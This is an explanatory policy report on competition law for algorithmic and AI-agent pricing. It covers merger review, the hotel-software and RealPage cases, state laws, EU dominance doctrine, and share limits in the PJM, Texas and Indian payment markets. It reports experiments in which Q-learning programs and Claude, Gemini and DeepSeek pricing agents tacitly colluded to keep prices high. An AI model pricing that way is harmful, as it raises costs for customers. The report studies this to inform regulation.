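Punishment is harder to assess. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) re-examined the apparent retaliation by Q-learning programs. The trained programs retaliated against any unexpected price, even an increase, and they kept undercutting an opponent that punished them permanently. This weakens the interpretation of Calvano and colleagues, although their programs did price close to the competitive level when they had no memory of past prices. Reviewers who look for a credible punishment and find none may also conclude that collusion is unlikely in a market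 where prices are already high.

A small seller might act as a maverick and hold down prices only because of the model it uses. In Lee's experiments, markets that included DeepSeek agents usually had lower prices than those with only Gemini or Claude agents. If a larger firm buys such a seller and replaces its agent, competition could weaken much more than you would expect from the seller's market share.

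Merger reviewers can learn about firms' AI capabilities and how firms deploy them only if they ask. NERA's *The Potential Impact of Agentic AI on Competition and Merger Review* argues that the usual framework for reviewing mergers between competitors still applies, but that assessments will need evidence on both.

### Simulating a merger between sellers

Simulations of mergers between sellers that use learning algorithms are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that vary the number of sellers. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes one in which profits fell quickly as firms were added but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten. Ten equal sellers have an HHI of 1,000, so some overcharge can persist well below the American threshold. But removing a seller from an experiment also removes its product, whereas a merged firm normally keeps both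 products.

The demand formula from the pricing experiments gives a better estimate of a merger's effect on prices. With four independent sellers, the competitive price is $1.33. If two of them merge and everyone still prices competitively, the merged firm charges about $1.43 for both products and the other two sellers charge about $1.35, so customers pay 5 cents more on average.

Suppose that all four sellers use agents that already charge $1.91, as Claude agents did in Lee's experiment. That is only 14 cents below the monopoly price of $2.05. Merger reviewers assess how much a merger would worsen competition, so a merger in a market where agents already collude can look fairly harmless. Reviewers can count earlier tacit collusion against the deal, but only if they recognise it.

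A proper simulation would also need to specify how the merged firm uses its agents, since different arrangements might well lead to different prices. The firm could use one Q-learning program to set both prices, or keep two programs and reward each for joint profit. With four products and 15 possible prices for each, the single program would need a table of 11.4 million entries, 15 times as many as each program had before.

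*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that a more advanced class of algorithms sometimes learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, by using the fact that similar prices produce similar results. If such algorithms become common, slow learning will be a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of collusion.

### Partnerships, licences and team hires

From 2024 to 2026, authorities had to decide whether several large AI deals counted as mergers. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, notes that Microsoft invested $12 billion in OpenAI in three rounds without triggering a formal merger filing. Caffarra argues that lawyers deliberately kept such stakes short of control, and proposes that firms regularly disclose their AI partnerships. If a partnership was effectively a merger, authorities could impose duties such as dealing with rivals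 on fair terms.

The CMA concluded in 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not since gained full control. It also found that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside its powers. But it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at the AI developer Inflection, and its licence to Inflection's technology, as a merger, which it cleared in 2024. Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* reports that none of the detailed UK and EU reviews of AI partnerships led to conditions.

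In the United States, hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology has become a common alternative to buying the company. Microsoft paid $650 million, described as a licensing fee, in its deal with Inflection, and Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought it the head of the data company Scale AI, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The largest example is the chipmaker Nvidia's $17 billion deal with a startup, Groq, for a non-exclusive licence and several executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. The department could impose a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

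American agencies can challenge a deal that didn't need a filing, but they have to find out about it first. In 2026 the FTC asked the public whether its filing rules capture these hires adequately. MLex (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said billion-dollar deals of this kind make him "a little nervous".

Some European authorities can also call in deals for review that fall below turnover thresholds. Italy has had this power since 2022 and Denmark since 2024. This power became more important in September 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. Italy used its power that year to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips, to the Commission, which approved the deal without conditions.

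A call-in power lets an authority review mergers below the turnover threshold. This could help when a merger involves a small provider whose software sets prices in a large market, but it wouldn't cover six sellers that each subscribe to A, because subscribing isn't a merger.

### What a review of deployments would copy

A review modelled on merger control could cover these cases by starting from the use of an agent instead of the purchase of a firm. It would probably have five parts:

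1. The provider notifies the authority when its software comes to price a set share of a market, or when it plans to pool data from competing clients. The duty suits the provider because each seller may not know what its rivals use.
2. A waiting period follows, which for American mergers is usually 30 days. Existing clients keep using the software, but the provider can't add competing sellers or start pooling their data.
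3. In a quick first phase, officials compare the owner-level and provider-level HHIs. They also check what the software maximises, whose data it uses and how often clients override it.
4. In a deeper second phase, officials run the sellers' actual agents in a simulated market, first with their current software and then with the proposed arrangement. They can also repeat Calvano and colleagues' test of forcing a price cut.
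5. The authority approves the deployment, blocks it or attaches remedies. It might require separate databases, make the software maximise each client's own profit, or have the provider transfer some clients to a rival.

Merger control is manageable because most deals go no further than a quick preliminary review. Firms reported 260 deals in the United States in November 2026 alone, according to Robinson's *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (2026). The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2023) explains that during the preliminary review, staff identify the important facts, carry out a first analysis and recommend whether to investigate. The deeper phase can also be narrow. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes a targeted request for information that the Justice Department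 introduced in 2026. For pricing software, a first request might cover only its objective and data sources.

Authorities would still depend on the information companies must provide in the notification form. The FTC introduced a more demanding merger form in February 2025, but a court struck it down a year later. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency thinks the older form, now back in use, collects too little information. For mergers involving pricing software, companies would have to disclose the markets in which their clients sell. Otherwise, the review could be as narrow as the LRO review appears to have been.

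Remedies may in one respect be easier to carry out than in ordinary mergers, because moving a seller to different software is simpler than splitting up a merged company. But rules about data or objectives need continuing checks, since a provider can change its code at any time.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a merger has a closing date, while a provider may update its software every week and gain clients one at a time. A 30-day wait for every update would delay security fixes and corrections to faulty prices, but exempting all updates would let a provider win approval for one agent and then replace it with another. The authority could approve a particular version and require a new filing only when the provider changes the model, objective or data sources. But an agent that keeps learning could start pricing differently without any of these changes.

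## What can the law do when no merger takes place?

Without a merger, authorities can use only the bans on anticompetitive agreements and on abuse of dominance. The ban on agreements can cover rivals that share a pricing algorithm, especially if the provider pools their confidential data, but it rarely covers separate agents that keep prices high without any contact. The ban on abuse of dominance applies to an algorithm provider mainly in the market for software, even if the harm occurs in the market whose prices the software sets.

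### Why separate agents usually escape

An ordinary cartel is still illegal if it uses software. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing on prices with rivals and writing pricing code to carry out the agreement. Tacit collusion is harder for the law to address because nobody has agreed to anything.

American courts accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement, but similar prices alone aren't enough, since competitors often react to the same conditions in the same way. The Third Circuit's appeals ruling on hotel pricing software, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), describes the extra evidence courts look for, known as plus factors. These include a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

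Four sellers whose Claude agents settled at $1.91, as in Lee's experiment, would provide little of this evidence. They would have a motive, but so does every seller. Keeping the price up may well be in each seller's interest if it expects the others to match a cut. Their agents would have exchanged only public prices.

A high HHI counts against a merger, but it can help sellers accused of price-fixing by providing an innocent explanation for their matching prices. The Third Circuit notes that evidence that sellers had a motive to fix prices and acted against their own interests may show only that the market has few sellers, who can keep prices up without any agreement.

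EU law is similar. Article 101 also bans "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement but still require some contact between the firms. In its *Wood Pulp* ruling of 1993, the EU's highest court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

### A shared provider as the missing link

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, rivals (the spokes) each deal with the same firm (the hub) and also have an understanding with one another (the rim). A shared algorithm provider is an obvious candidate for the hub, but the rim is harder to prove. In the ten-seller market, A's six contracts don't by themselves prove that its users had an understanding with one another.

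The EU's highest court considered a simple case of this kind in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system, and its operator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent limit on online discounts. The court held that authorities could presume an agency that knew of the message had joined in, unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. But the court also held that sending the message didn't prove an agency had read it.

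A hub can be liable even if it sells nothing in the market. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the same court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped chemical makers run cartels, though the consultancy made no chemicals.

### The same hotel software in two courts

Two American appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same software, which recommends hotel room prices and now belongs to Cendyn.

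In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests sued Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had adopted Cendyn's pricing software one by one over about a decade, starting in 2004. Cendyn advertised that its clients accepted 90 percent of the software's recommendations, though hotels could override them. The guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another to follow the software, and argued instead that the separate licences had together raised prices.

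The court rejected this argument because no licence limited how a hotel could compete. It also found that Cendyn, like a hotel's tax adviser, wasn't part of the supply chain for hotel rooms. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Las Vegas hotel guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another. The court said in a footnote that its analysis might have been different if they had.

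Guests in Atlantic City did make that allegation, and in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived their case against Cendyn and a group of casino hotels. The guests claimed Cendyn's software combined each hotel's private prices and occupancy figures with those of its rivals. The hotels allegedly accepted the software's prices 90 percent of the time, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode it. A former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

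According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. Inflation accounts for part of that increase, since American consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over the same period. But casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. The judges could think of no explanation other than collusion for why the hotels kept prices up while rooms stood empty. They ruled only that the claim was plausible, so the guests who sued must still prove that the software works as they say.

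Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* calls them a split, while Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) suggests they may be compatible, because only one complaint alleged pooled data. The courts also answered different questions, since the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the hotels in its case had agreed with one another, which was the main issue in the Atlantic City case.

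### May rivals buy the same good software?

The strongest defence is that firms may lawfully buy the best tool available, even if their rivals have bought it too. The Ninth Circuit imagines a research firm that tells many hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling late check-outs, but each would still gain by offering a better deal than its neighbours. A rule against sharing suppliers would force some hotels to use worse research or none. In the Atlantic City case, a think tank asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas.

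The Third Circuit replied that such programs run separately for each firm. The hotels, by contrast, had allegedly sent private data to a single hub and received prices that they trusted their rivals not to undercut. The court quoted a former acting head of the FTC, who said that if "a guy named Bob" may not legally collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

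The defence is convincing for a program that uses each client's own data and leaves the client to choose a price, but much less so when the recommended price goes straight into the booking system and staff need permission to change it. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a provider binding control over its prices. That question would arise directly if an AI agent set prices without human approval. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the Las Vegas ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, despite an expert consensus that such software can raise prices.

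### What the RealPage settlement changed

Unlike the Las Vegas case, the case against RealPage concerned confidential information shared between competitors. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software used landlords' confidential leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts to recommend rents to their competitors. The department alleged that landlords had agreed to share this information and to use software they knew would align their prices.

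Under the settlement between the department and RealPage:

- The software may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from narrow exceptions.
- Private data used to train the models must be at least 12 months old and may not come from leases still in force.
- RealPage may not train its existing models to distinguish areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
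- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department may extend by up to 18 months.

In May 2026, a federal judge approved RealPage's antitrust settlement with the Department of Justice (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage pays no penalty under the settlement (Real Estate News, 2025, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*), and WSOC-TV reports that the company didn't have to admit wrongdoing.

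Nine states are still suing RealPage, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that around the start of October a court refused to dismiss their case. RealPage had argued that its federal settlement left the states with nothing to pursue. The attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington may also seek fines and court orders. Law360 reports that they can't claim damages for residents, because the renters' settlements already cover those claims.

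Those settlements total nearly $360 million and cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved them. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that renters paid an extra $1.26 billion a year, and at that rate the settlements would cover about three and a half months of extra rent. The estimate is for 2019 and the settling companies deny wrongdoing, but the comparison suggests that private lawsuits may not deter a profitable arrangement.

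The federal settlement changes the data that the software uses, but not how many landlords use it. RealPage may still price most apartments priced with commercial software, and landlords may still accept nearly every recommendation. The software can also use public rents, and Q-learning programs in the laboratory colluded using only one another's public prices. The settlement also would not correct a model that underestimates how readily tenants leave.

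### State laws on pricing algorithms

California and New York have gone further than the RealPage settlement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

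The first ban adds fairly little, because California law already prohibited such agreements. The second applies even without an agreement between rivals, but the law doesn't define coercion. Charging a client a penalty whenever it overrides the software would presumably qualify as coercion, but it is less clear whether scoring clients on their overrides, as Cendyn allegedly did, would. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust law, because a complaint needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

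New York's law covers only residential rents and took effect in December 2025. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. The state therefore doesn't have to prove a separate agreement between the landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech and that the ban would apply even when they rest on public data.

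Neither law depends on market share, so both cover a program with two small clients in the same way as one that prices half the apartments in a city. Authorities therefore don't have to define a market, but the laws can also cover software too small to affect prices, as the smaller battery providers in Australia may have been.

### When does a provider count as dominant?

The laws on dominance don't require an agreement, but they apply only to a firm with great market power. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent, and the Commission has traditionally thought it unlikely below 40. The lowest well-known exception is British Airways, which lost a case with a share of 39.7 percent. American courts usually expect a larger share. In *Alcoa* (1945), an influential appeals ruling, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful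 and 33 percent was certainly too little. American courts today rarely find monopoly power below 50 percent and infer it much more readily above 70.

An authority must still prove abuse, since a provider may have won its share by offering better software. Abuse could include exclusive contracts that keep clients from trying a rival's program. The Justice Department's monopoly claim against RealPage concerned pricing software, not apartments. The department alleged that the company's confidential data kept other software makers from competing unless they made similar deals with landlords.

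It is much less clear whether a provider can be dominant in a market where it sells nothing. Provider A sets prices for 60 percent of sales in the ten-seller market, but its own market share is zero. EU law defines dominance as the power to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. A could have that power over its clients if they had no good alternative, but it would be hard to show that A has it over the clients' customers as long as each client can override the price.

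The closest European precedent is *Piau* (2005), in which a football player's agent challenged the rules that FIFA, the sport's world governing body, had made for his profession. The EU's lower court held that FIFA could be dominant in the market for agents' services without buying them itself, because it acted through its members and the clubs that did, but the court found no abuse. The case for dominance is weaker for a software provider, whose clients aren't its members and can cancel their contracts. Still, the ruling shows that a firm's own sales don't always determine whether it is dominant in Europe. The Ninth Circuit's comparison of Cendyn to a tax adviser suggests that American courts would be less receptive to this reasoning.

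### Could the provider's clients be dominant together?

EU law can also treat several independent firms as collectively dominant if they act as a single entity in the market. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the EU's highest court said that collective dominance doesn't require an agreement, since other economic links may be enough. A shared pricing algorithm could plausibly be such a link.

Collective dominance is the part of existing law that comes closest to a provider-level count. Each of A's six users has a 10 percent share and is far from dominant alone, but together they hold 60 percent, above the level at which EU courts presume dominance. Treating them as collectively dominant wouldn't make them one firm, so they would remain subject to the ban on price-fixing.

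The authority would first have to show that the six act together. Courts test this with the same three conditions they apply to coordination in merger cases. Shared software may make monitoring easier, but evidence that agents punish price cuts is mixed. B's users and the independent seller together hold 40 percent of the market and might undercut the group.

The authority would then have to prove an abuse. If the users only charge high prices, it must show that the prices are unfair, which generally means that they are far above costs and also unreasonable, either in themselves or compared with similar products. Recent cases have mostly involved medicines whose prices had risen several-fold. An extra $25 on a monthly rent of $1,500 is less than 2 percent, so it would almost certainly not count as unfair, however many tenants paid it.

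American law has no real equivalent, and courts have mostly rejected attempts to treat several firms as sharing a monopoly. The FTC has a separate power to ban unfair methods of competition, which doesn't always require an agreement. It tried to use this against four makers of petrol additives whose similar pricing practices had made prices more uniform. In 1984 an appeals court overturned its order in the *Ethyl* case because the firms had acted independently and had legitimate business reasons for the practices.

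### Duties that start at a number

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids many of these problems by imposing duties on very large platforms without requiring proof of dominance or harm. It applies to a fixed list of "core platform services", such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper, and so subject to the duties, if it meets all of these conditions:

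- It has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and provides the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has reached both user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets the thresholds must tell the Commission within two months. It can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds. Gatekeepers must, among other things, let users take their data elsewhere and treat rivals fairly in rankings. The test counts users, with a threshold of 45 million, or about a tenth of the EU's population, so nobody has to define the market or calculate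 a market share.

The list of services includes virtual assistants, though it doesn't mention AI agents. The Act defines virtual assistants broadly as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices, so a shopping agent would probably qualify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. The three-year condition could still delay the presumption for a service that has grown so fast. By early 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies as gatekeepers, none of them for a virtual assistant.

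The Commission has meanwhile approached AI through other services and ordinary competition law. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, even though they didn't meet the thresholds. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and how it must share search data, including with AI chatbot providers. In December 2025 it also opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's policy restricting rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. Two months later it told Meta it intended to order measures to protect competition while the case continued.

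All these steps concern access to customers, which matters a great deal for assistants that shop. The DMA's thresholds fit pricing software poorly, because the people who pay the prices don't use the program. If a provider like RealPage worked for a few thousand European landlords, it could set the rents of millions of tenants, none of whom would be its end users.

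## Where are participants' shares in automated markets already limited?

Some markets limit powerful participants without waiting for a merger, an agreement or proof of abuse. The effect of these limits depends heavily on what happens when a participant exceeds them. American electricity markets have had such limits for decades, and their software can replace a powerful seller's offer before it affects the price. India has adopted a cap on payment apps but has postponed it twice and never enforced it.

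### A test inside the market software

PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in the eastern United States. Owners of power plants offer their output, and PJM's software picks the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading any power line. It does this a day ahead and again every five minutes.

A full power line can turn one area into a small market of its own. Suppose a city needs 700 MW and the lines into it can carry only 500. Plants inside the city must supply the other 200, however cheap electricity is elsewhere, and their owners could charge far more than it costs them. PJM's software looks for this kind of power with the three-pivotal-supplier test. A supplier is pivotal if the market can't meet demand without it, and the test asks whether three suppliers are pivotal together:

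1. The software finds a line that has reached its limit, and the plants that could relieve it.
2. It adds up how much relief each owner could supply at up to 1.5 times the market price.
3. It removes the two largest owners and the owner it is testing.
4. If the remaining owners can't supply enough, the tested owner fails.

If $S$ is the total supply, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the supplies of the two largest owners, $S_j$ is the supply of the tested owner and $D$ is the amount needed, owner $j$ fails when

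$$\frac{S - S_1 - S_2 - S_j}{D} \leq 1$$

If the tested owner is one of the two largest suppliers, the software removes the three largest. Removing three suppliers instead of one takes into account possible tacit collusion among them.

PJM can act on a failed test because owners submit two offers for each plant, a price-based offer that they choose themselves and a cost-based offer that follows PJM's rules. For example, a gas plant that burns 7 million British thermal units per MWh, at $4 per million, has a fuel cost of $28 per MWh. The rules let the owner add 10 percent, which gives a cost-based offer of $30.80 per MWh before other running costs. If the owner asks for $200 per MWh and fails the test, the software is supposed to use $30.80 instead.

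The plant still receives the market price, which may be well above its own offer. Failing the test therefore does little harm to an owner that did not intend to raise prices, so such a strict test is easier to justify.

### Pivotal with 5 percent of the market

The HHI can miss this kind of power entirely. For example, a market with 10,000 MW of capacity might have 11 suppliers: two with 1,500 MW each (15 percent), five with 1,000 MW (10 percent) and four with 500 MW (5 percent). The HHI is 2 × 225 + 5 × 100 + 4 × 25 = 1,050, far below the American merger threshold of 1,800. It stays at 1,050 all day, but the test results change with demand.

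| Demand | HHI | Suppliers with 15% | Suppliers with 10% | Suppliers with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 MW | 1,050 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6,200 MW | 1,050 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 6,800 MW | 1,050 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

When the software tests a supplier with 5 percent, it removes 1,500 + 1,500 + 500 MW, which leaves 6,500 MW. That is enough to meet demand of 6,200 MW but not 6,800 MW. If demand reaches 8,800 MW, a supplier with 15 percent becomes pivotal on its own, because the other ten can supply only 8,500 MW. At least 300 MW then has to come from that supplier at whatever price it asks, up to PJM's general ceiling on offers.

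Demand matters so much because most electricity users do not see the price and cannot wait for a lower one. Under the Cournot formula, a market with an HHI of 714 has an average markup of 3.6 percent of the price when the elasticity of demand is 2, and 71 percent when it is 0.1.

PJM's hourly HHI averaged 714 in 2025 and never rose above 1,006, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The report is by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market for abuse. But when the monitor applied a pivotal-supplier test to the whole day-ahead market, three suppliers were jointly pivotal on 348 days, or 95.3 percent of the year, up from 49.5 percent in 2024. The increase came from more days of very high demand, not from a sharp rise in concentration.

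A pivotal supplier may gain nothing from a higher market price if it has already sold its output at a fixed price or has to buy electricity for its own retail customers. So the 95.3 percent measures how often suppliers could have raised prices together, which is much more often than they did.

PJM also tests owners, not the software that bids for them. Suppose the four smallest suppliers in the example all let one algorithm provider control their bids. Counting them as one participant with 2,000 MW raises the HHI only to 1,350. But every supplier now fails the pivotal test at a demand of 5,800 MW, a level at which they all passed before. The three largest participants have 5,000 MW between them, and the remaining 5,000 MW can't meet demand. Applying the pivotal test by provider would therefore have detected a change that left the HHI well below 1,800.

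### How well does automatic mitigation work?

The local test rarely leads to a capped offer. Among plants that PJM scheduled to relieve local constraints in 2025, capped offers made up 2.1 percent of running hours in the day-ahead market and 1.4 percent in the real-time market. But Monitoring Analytics thinks that some plants have lasting local market power and would have raised prices significantly without the test. For six of the ten most congested facilities, an average of three or fewer suppliers could provide relief. When there are only three, the test removes them all, so each one fails.

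Offers in the energy market are mostly close to cost. The net effect of markups on the average real-time price in 2025 was slightly below zero, and the monitor judged the market's results competitive. Nobody can say how much of this is due to mitigation, because there is no otherwise identical market without the test. But the same report describes several ways suppliers escape mitigation.

The most basic gap is that PJM caps offers when a local market fails the test but does nothing when three suppliers are pivotal across the whole region. On 156 days in 2025, up from 88 in 2024, suppliers that were pivotal across the region set real-time prices with markups of more than $100 per MWh.

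A plant can keep its markup even when its owner fails the local test. Plants whose owners had failed the test accounted for 16 percent of the cases in which a plant set the real-time price. In about one in six of the cases involving these plants, the offer included a positive markup, which should have been impossible if PJM had used the plant's cost-based offer.

This happens because the software chooses whichever offer looks cheaper when it schedules the plant. PJM's operating manual (2025) sets out a rule of this kind for emergencies and extreme weather, when competition is likely to be weakest. Suppose a 100 MW plant has a cost-based offer of $40 per MWh, and its owner submits a price-based offer of $30 per MWh for the first 50 MW and $300 for the rest. If the software needs 50 MW, it picks the price-based offer, which costs $1,500 an hour, over the cost-based one, which costs $2,000.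 When demand rises later, the next 50 MW cost $300 per MWh.

Owners can also exploit the plant's operating limits. A low-priced offer might require the plant to run for a whole day when it could stop after four hours. In the day-ahead market, plants that failed the test ran 28 percent of their hours on price-based offers that were less flexible than their cost-based offers.

In October 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, accepted PJM's proposal to fix this by putting every plant that fails the test on its cost-based offer, with flexible operating limits. But PJM had tied the change to new software for modelling a common type of gas plant. When the monitor reported in March 2026, that software had no firm completion date, so the old rules were still in force.

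The cost benchmark is also in dispute. The monitor classes $6.35 of the average 2025 price of $50.73 per MWh as related to market power. Markups over cost-based offers were about zero, so nearly all of this amount came from the 10 percent allowance and maintenance costs, which the monitor thinks owners shouldn't be able to include. Monitoring Analytics (2026) reports that this part of the price rose from $5.75 in the first half of 2025 to $7.57 in the first half of 2026. If the benchmark is too high, an owner can pass every check and still charge more than the competitive price.

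### Permission to sell at market prices

FERC also screens sellers before they enter the market. A company needs its permission to sell wholesale electricity at market prices instead of regulated, cost-based ones. Two screens look for market power:

- The market share screen asks whether the seller has less than 20 percent of the uncommitted capacity in its area in every season. Uncommitted capacity is what remains after a seller has met its existing obligations.
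- The pivotal supplier screen asks whether the area could meet its wholesale demand at the annual peak without the seller.

A seller that fails either screen faces a presumption of market power. It can rebut the presumption with a more detailed study, propose its own safeguards or accept cost-based prices. A seller can pass one screen and fail the other. If the 11 suppliers in the example had no other obligations and demand peaked at 8,800 MW, the two largest, with 15 percent each, would pass the share screen but fail the pivotal one.

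This is closer to a licence than to merger control, because it applies whether a seller grew through mergers or on its own. Large sellers must also make their case again every three years. But in 2019 FERC stopped requiring the screens from most sellers in PJM and similar markets, reasoning that monitoring and automatic mitigation already protect buyers there. Gaps in PJM's mitigation therefore matter more than they would if FERC still used the screens as a second check.

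### The Texas ownership cap

Texas has a true share cap in its electricity market. The Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* (2026) says that a generating company may not "own and control" more than 20 percent of the generating capacity located in a region or able to deliver to it. The cap dates from the opening of the state's retail electricity market, and a company's share includes its affiliates' capacity. Public Utility Commission of Texas rules require generators to report their capacity and companies above the limit to file a plan for reducing their market power.

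The cap is easy to check because power plants are large, few and slow to build, but the total capacity it is measured against can include plants that are unable to run at a given time. Suppose a region has 100 GW of capacity, 40 of it solar, and the law counts solar at its full rating. A company with 20 GW of gas plants has exactly 20 percent of the total, but after sunset it has a third of the capacity that can still run. The state commission also adopted a rule in 2006 that treats a generator with less than 5 percent of capacity as having no market power across the whole Texas grid. In the example with 11 suppliers, however, a supplier with 4.9 percent would fail PJM's test at a demand of 6,800 MW.

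Because the Texas cap applies to capacity a company "owns and controls", it also appears to miss a company that decides what a plant offers but doesn't own the plant. A 2007 Texas bill would have covered companies that own, control, or own and control capacity "in any combination", but the law still has the older wording. The wider wording could have let Texas count plants that a generating company runs for others. It might still have missed a pure software firm like the ones that bid for Australian batteries, since the cap applies only to generating companies. A 2023 bill to raise the limit to 25 percent didn't become law either.

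### India's cap on payment apps

India's cap covers far more people and has a much worse record. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money instantly between bank accounts from a phone. They can use their bank's app or another company's, and most payments start in two non-bank apps, PhonePe and Google Pay. UPI isn't strictly an automated market, because people decide what to pay, but one organisation, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), processes every transaction and knows which app started it.

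In November 2020 NPCI announced that no third-party app could handle more than 30 percent of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. The cap was mainly meant to limit the damage if a leading app failed. Market power over prices was a lesser concern because UPI payments were free for users and shops. Deccan Chronicle notes that the cap doesn't apply to banks' own apps. Many of those banks are among NPCI's owners, so the exemption looks awkward, though the banks' apps are far smaller than the two leading ones.

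Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reports that NPCI has twice extended the deadline for existing apps to comply with the cap on UPI market share, from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024 and then to 31 December 2026. As of 30 November 2026, NPCI had made no decision about the latest deadline, but people familiar with the matter expected a third, shorter extension. NPCI may also raise the cap, though PhonePe would exceed even a 40 percent cap.

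| Share of UPI payments | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Both | 85.1% | 77.0% |
| Their contribution to the HHI | 3,674 | 3,052 |

Outlook Business (2026) reports that the two apps' combined share first fell below 80 percent in May 2026. Smaller rivals gained what the two apps lost while NPCI wasn't enforcing the cap. The prospect of enforcement may have encouraged investors to back those rivals, but the market-share figures can't show whether it did.

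NPCI has all the data it needs, so the difficulty is choosing a remedy. Blocking an app's payments above the 30 percent limit would leave people unable to pay in shops. Under its 2021 procedure, NPCI instead requires an app that exceeds the limit to slow or stop new sign-ups, while existing users are unaffected. It can also grant exemptions of up to six months.

That remedy protects users but works slowly. If PhonePe signed up no new users and its existing users kept making the same number of payments, total UPI payments would have to grow by half before its share fell from 45 to 30 percent. At 25 percent growth a year, that would take nearly two years. It would take longer if existing users paid more often, as they probably would.

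Smaller apps also need money to attract the users the leaders turn away. NPCI had planned to help them with a fee of 0.4 percent on some merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, or 20 rupees on a purchase of 5,000. But Hindustan Times' *National Payments body pushes UPI merchant discount rate implementation till after Diwali* (2026) reports that NPCI postponed the fee in October. It still wasn't in force at the end of November, which is the main reason people expect another extension of the cap.

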